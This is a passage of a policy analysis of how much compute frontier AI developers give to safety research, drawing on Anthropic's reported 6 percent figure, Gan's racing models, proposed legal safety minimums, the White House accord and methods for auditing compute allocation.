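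The size of the gap is much harder to apply to other companies or to a legal requirement. It comes from one company's voluntary pledge, which had no audit and no penalty, so it is evidence that large shortfalls happen but not of how large the next one will be. If a developer delivered only 5 to 10 percent of the 14.5 percent share from Gan's exercise under uncertainty, safety research would get 0.7 to 1.5 percent of compute, far less than the 5 percent that Gan assumes a developer provides without any promise.

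The episode provides even less evidence about σ, the productivity of safety research, or α, its returns to extra compute. The team's complaints suggest that more chips would have helped, so α was probably above zero for some of its projects. But OpenAI never compared similar teams working on similar problems, one with 2 percent of the compute and the other with 20 percent, which would have measured α.

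## What share do developers spend on safety now, and could a required share be enforced?

The dispute over OpenAI's pledge was hard to settle because the company never published how much compute its safety research received. The best such figure now comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work.

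### How Anthropic counted

Safety work here includes alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Some research serves both safety and capability, so a company's reported safety share depends on how it counts that research. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic counted compute that advanced both equally as capability work and therefore calls its figure conservative. If a tenth of research compute served both purposes equally, crediting half of it to safety would raise the share from 6 to 11 percent.

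For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the safety share was about 12 percent. If the 6 percent covers all research, AI-run work used at most about half of the research compute, because otherwise its safety part alone would exceed 6 percent of the total. AI-run work may have the higher safety share because safety research is easier to hand to AI agents than most of Anthropic's other research, or because the biggest capability jobs are training runs that people start.

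Anthropic also reports that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development by August, up from 1 percent in March. A model "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while people oversee the work. Gan's premise that AI systems do much of the research is therefore only partly true so far.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports the company's caveats. Compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort because some safety research depends more on human expertise, and developers have no standard method for such measurements. A single week's figure can also be unrepresentative, because one large training run or a round of tests before a release could change the share considerably.

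### Converting to a share of all compute

Gan's usual 5 percent is a share of all compute, not only of research compute. Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026, which puts at least 73 percent of its first-half compute spending outside service to paying customers, allows a rough conversion:

0.06 × 0.73 = 0.044

or about 4.4 percent of all compute. Leaving out free users as well, with the estimate from Tom's Hardware, lowers the result to 4.0 percent. It could also be higher, because the 73 percent is a minimum, but work that Anthropic labels as safety can't exceed 6 percent of the total. The calculation also combines six months of spending with one week of computing, and the week came after the six months had ended.

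This range is close enough to 5 percent to make little difference in Gan's model. Safety shares of 4 to 6 percent give learning multipliers of 0.95 to 1.05 and a risk of catastrophe of roughly 73 to 77 percent, compared with 75 percent at Gan's usual share. But Gan's developer has 10 units of capability compute for each unit of safety compute, while Anthropic has nearly 16 by its own cautious count.

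Safety's share of all compute can also change without any decision about safety. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, fungible pool", according to the filing Gan quotes, and the part of the spending that went to serving paying customers fell from at most 44 percent in the first half of 2025 to at most 27 percent a year later. If safety had received 6 percent of research compute in both periods, its share of all compute would have risen from about 3.4 to 4.4 percent only because the customers' share fell. A legal minimum would therefore have to state whether it is a share of research compute or of all compute.

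OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable figure. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* gives a total for OpenAI, equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, but does not divide it between research and serving customers. Anthropic had significantly less, though probably over a million. If Anthropic had exactly a million and gave 4.4 percent to safety, OpenAI could have matched that amount with 2.6 percent of its chips. Epoch AI has even less information about Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, because their parent companies use computing power for many other things.

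### Why a developer may choose too little

Suppose three developers each cause a third of the hazard, as in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. If one of them raises its safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent by taking compute from its customers, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 percent. If all three do so, it falls to 58 percent. A developer that acts alone gives up as much compute as it would if all three acted, but achieves less than a third of the risk reduction and protects its rivals as much as itself.

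Racing makes this worse. In Gan's model, each developer chooses a constant share of compute for capability research, while safety research gets 5 percent and customers get the rest. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys everyone's payoff. If none happens, each developer receives

payoff = e^(−rT) × (prize × chance of winning + B)

where T is the month in which it finishes the takeoff period, r is a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, and B is what it keeps even if it loses. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

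Gan then asks how much cumulative hazard another month of delay must remove before slowing down is worthwhile:

common rule: r = 0.0025

racing: N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 0.0075 + 0.075 = 0.0825

N is the number of developers, κ is the advantage from arriving a month earlier (0.075), and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain (one half). The discount rate counts three times in the race because each developer considers only its own third of the benefit from lower hazard. The second term represents each developer's chance to take the prize from the other two. It disappears under a common rule because all three slow down together and one of them still wins the prize.

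A racing developer therefore accepts a month of delay only if it adds 33 times as much safety. The race ends at what Gan calls full speed, where the risk is 75 percent. The best common rule for the developers cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of compute, lengthens the takeoff period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6 percent. If the rule can add at most 12 months of delay, the risk is 47 percent.

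These numbers aren't evidence that real developers race this hard, because Gan chose κ to make the model's developers pick a 50 percent research share. If an early arrival mattered half as much, they would pick 8 percent, and the risk would be 49 percent. But the model shows how the two incentives reinforce each other. Without the contest for the prize, the risk falls to 12 percent. If instead each developer fully counts the hazard from its own research, the risk falls to 33 percent.

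Anthropic's filing gives some evidence of the pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, Mowshowitz concludes that the company won't slow down on its own and that it expects to lose to rivals unless it gets AI to automate the work of improving AI.

A minimum safety share doesn't remove this pressure. The table gives Gan's results when every developer must meet the minimum. The last column applies the same equations with capability research held at 50 percent.

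| Required safety share | Capability research share in the race | Risk in the race | Risk if capability research stays at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 65% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 46% |

When development becomes safer, each developer has less reason to hold back, so the race speeds up and undoes about a quarter of the benefit. With a minimum safety share of 25 percent, developers give all their remaining compute to capability research and stop serving customers. This extreme result comes from assuming that customers bring developers nothing, but any developer could respond this way to some extent. A second minimum, for the compute used to serve customers, would prevent it.

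Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study the price of compute instead. In their model, racing developers buy compute and divide it between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and performance, which helps them win. If the developers are alike, a higher price leads to more safety only when performance grows faster with compute than safety does. In Gan's baseline, compute speeds up capability research more than safety research, so Jones's idea of taxing AI chips might help even before anyone spends the revenue. If the reverse were true, the tax could do harm.

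### The proposed minimums

Bengio and colleagues (2024) called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. If this applied to compute, and everything Anthropic doesn't use for paying customers counted as research, a third would be about 24 percent of Anthropic's total compute. That is more than five times the share it now uses for safety, although "ethical use" could include work that Anthropic doesn't count as safety.

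The AI Futures Project proposes almost the same minimum for safety, 25 percent, but adds the 70 percent minimum for customers. By Gan's equations, a developer that kept to both minimums throughout the takeoff period would finish it in about 33 months instead of 18, with a risk of about 12 percent. The AI Futures Project assumes that this much safety research would advance capability as much as devoting another 5 percent of compute to capability research. If so, the period would last about 28 months.

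Both calculations leave out foreign rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds a second country, six months behind, that keeps racing. If the leading country adopts the two compute minimums, worldwide risk falls from 80 to 41 percent. If it adopts a monthly risk ceiling instead, worldwide risk rises to 97 percent, because the ceiling slows the leader late in the takeoff period and lets the other country catch up when capability is already dangerous. The minimums spread the delay over the whole period.

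The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes waiting until automated AI research passes thresholds for serious risk, then giving developers incentives to move resources to customers and new applications, or to research that makes further automation safer.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the main US agreement so far, contains none of these minimums. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, and doesn't limit the pace of development or the compute used for it.

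In Gan's model, such an accord doesn't slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speed as before. Its audits could still lower the risk by improving safety research, though developers would then race faster, offsetting 26 to 34 percent of the gain. The model doesn't include the direct effects of monitoring. An auditor who catches a dangerous AI model before its release could do a lot of good without any rule about compute.

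### Publishing the research to avoid classifying it

A company that has to spend a quarter of its compute on safety has a reason to label other work as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to tell the two apart, because companies know much more about their own research than regulators do, and most projects will probably serve both safety and other purposes.

The group's solution is to make companies publish the code and results of everything they run on the required safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay for all the work but share the benefit with its competitors. The auditor would then mainly have to check that the work is public. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

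Safety research is most useful when it runs on a developer's newest models and production code, which the developer least wants to reveal. A strict publication rule might therefore lead companies to run safety experiments on older or artificial systems, where the results may not carry over to the newest models. To reduce this problem, the group proposes that, with prior approval, companies could withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions, and auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any capability gains became public.

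Anthropic has already shown that it wants to keep much about its AI development private. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its researchers and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the cofounder Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had redacted a lot from the report because revealing what drives the speedup would have harmed the company commercially and shown others how to speed up.

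That second concern is serious for any publication rule, but Gan's racing model gives a reason to publish even more. If every developer immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead and each would bear the full hazard from its own research, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, publication would fall short of this, because companies would delay releases or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use what they published. The AI Futures Project's narrower rule covers only safety compute, so it discourages companies from hiding capability research in that compute but does not affect the race in the rest.

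### Checking where the compute goes

Counting chips is easier than checking what they are used for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what inspectors can verify now or soon. Cloud providers can also tell whether a job trains a model or runs one, according to work that Gan cites. That distinction helps less when AI agents do the research. Running a model as a researcher may look much the same at the hardware level as running one for a customer, so someone has to examine what the job was for.

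Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to verify how companies divide their compute. Companies would log every job with its user, chips, time, model and data. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into capability and other work, and convert the use of different chips into a common unit. Each company would publish its shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from its non-capability work, with each project's chance of being chosen proportional to the compute it used.

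Such a sample could reveal a good deal. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless compute actually served capability research, the chance that none of the 30 projects came from that tenth would be

0.9^30 = 0.04

If the mislabelled share were 2 percent, the chance of drawing a mislabelled project would be 55 percent. The auditor would also have to recognise from the project's description that it was mislabelled, which is harder than drawing it.

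To enforce a required share, auditors need a definition of capability research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They accept that no definition can track exactly which work improves models, and want one that experts can apply consistently and companies can't easily evade. Anthropic treated mixed work in a similar way when it calculated its 6 percent figure.

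This caution makes evasion harder, but it could also discourage safety research that happens to improve capability, because it would use up a company's capability allowance. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) want accounting rules that resist gaming without discouraging companies from reducing risks, and the two aims conflict here.

The customer minimum also has loopholes. A company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with its models and count the work as customer service, or it could train new models on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customer data. It would also place auditors inside companies and give them the same access as privileged employees. It thinks whistleblower interviews might be enough if penalties were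 harsh.

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak against companies that try to cheat, but argue that additional checks could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error is larger than Anthropic's whole safety share. An audit could then confirm that a company was near a 25 percent minimum but could hardly distinguish 5 percent from nothing. And if a company had only 5 percent of its compute left for capability research, secretly using another 6 percent for it would speed that research up by nearly half in Gan's model.

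### Growing compute makes hidden work more dangerous

A fixed percentage error also hides more chips each month as compute grows. If compute grows eightfold over 18 months, 6 percent of the final amount equals 48 percent of the starting amount, almost as much as the developer originally used for all its capability research.

*Agreements Have a Clock* analyzes a similar problem for two countries that agree to pause capability research for 36 months. The country that is behind may cheat, and the leader needs time to detect the cheating and respond before the other country catches up. If both countries' chips keep multiplying during the pause, a secret program that starts later catches up faster, even though the visible gap in capability hasn't changed.

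Cheating doesn't pay if inspectors are likely enough to discover it in time. With a response window of w months, the required rate of discovery is

discoveries per month = 0.383 ÷ w

The 0.383 measures how tempting cheating is under the payoffs Gan chose. More intensive inspection costs more, and neither country will pay more than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, this limits the rate to 0.056 a month, so the window can't be shorter than 6.9 months.

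| Months into the pause | Months a secret program needs to catch up | Discoveries per month needed to deter cheating | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. If inspection costs half as much, it lasts until month 31.8, and if inspection costs twice as much, the countries never agree. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement ends after 10.9 months.

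At the start of the pause, inspectors have only a 32 percent chance of discovering a secret program before it catches up. This is enough to deter a government with Gan's payoffs from cheating, but it would do little to reassure a rival that wanted to be sure. The dates also depend on payoffs that Gan made up for illustration. If the game uses the much higher risks from the 75 percent scenario, the countries can sustain an agreement only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart would not be believable.

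Requiring a set amount of safety research can make such a pause last longer. If the trailing country agrees to match the leader's safety research, both countries gain more from keeping the agreement. In the original example, the agreement then lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. Inspectors would have to verify the research as well as the pause, so the longer agreement is worth having only if the extra verification raises the cost of inspection by less than 27 percent.
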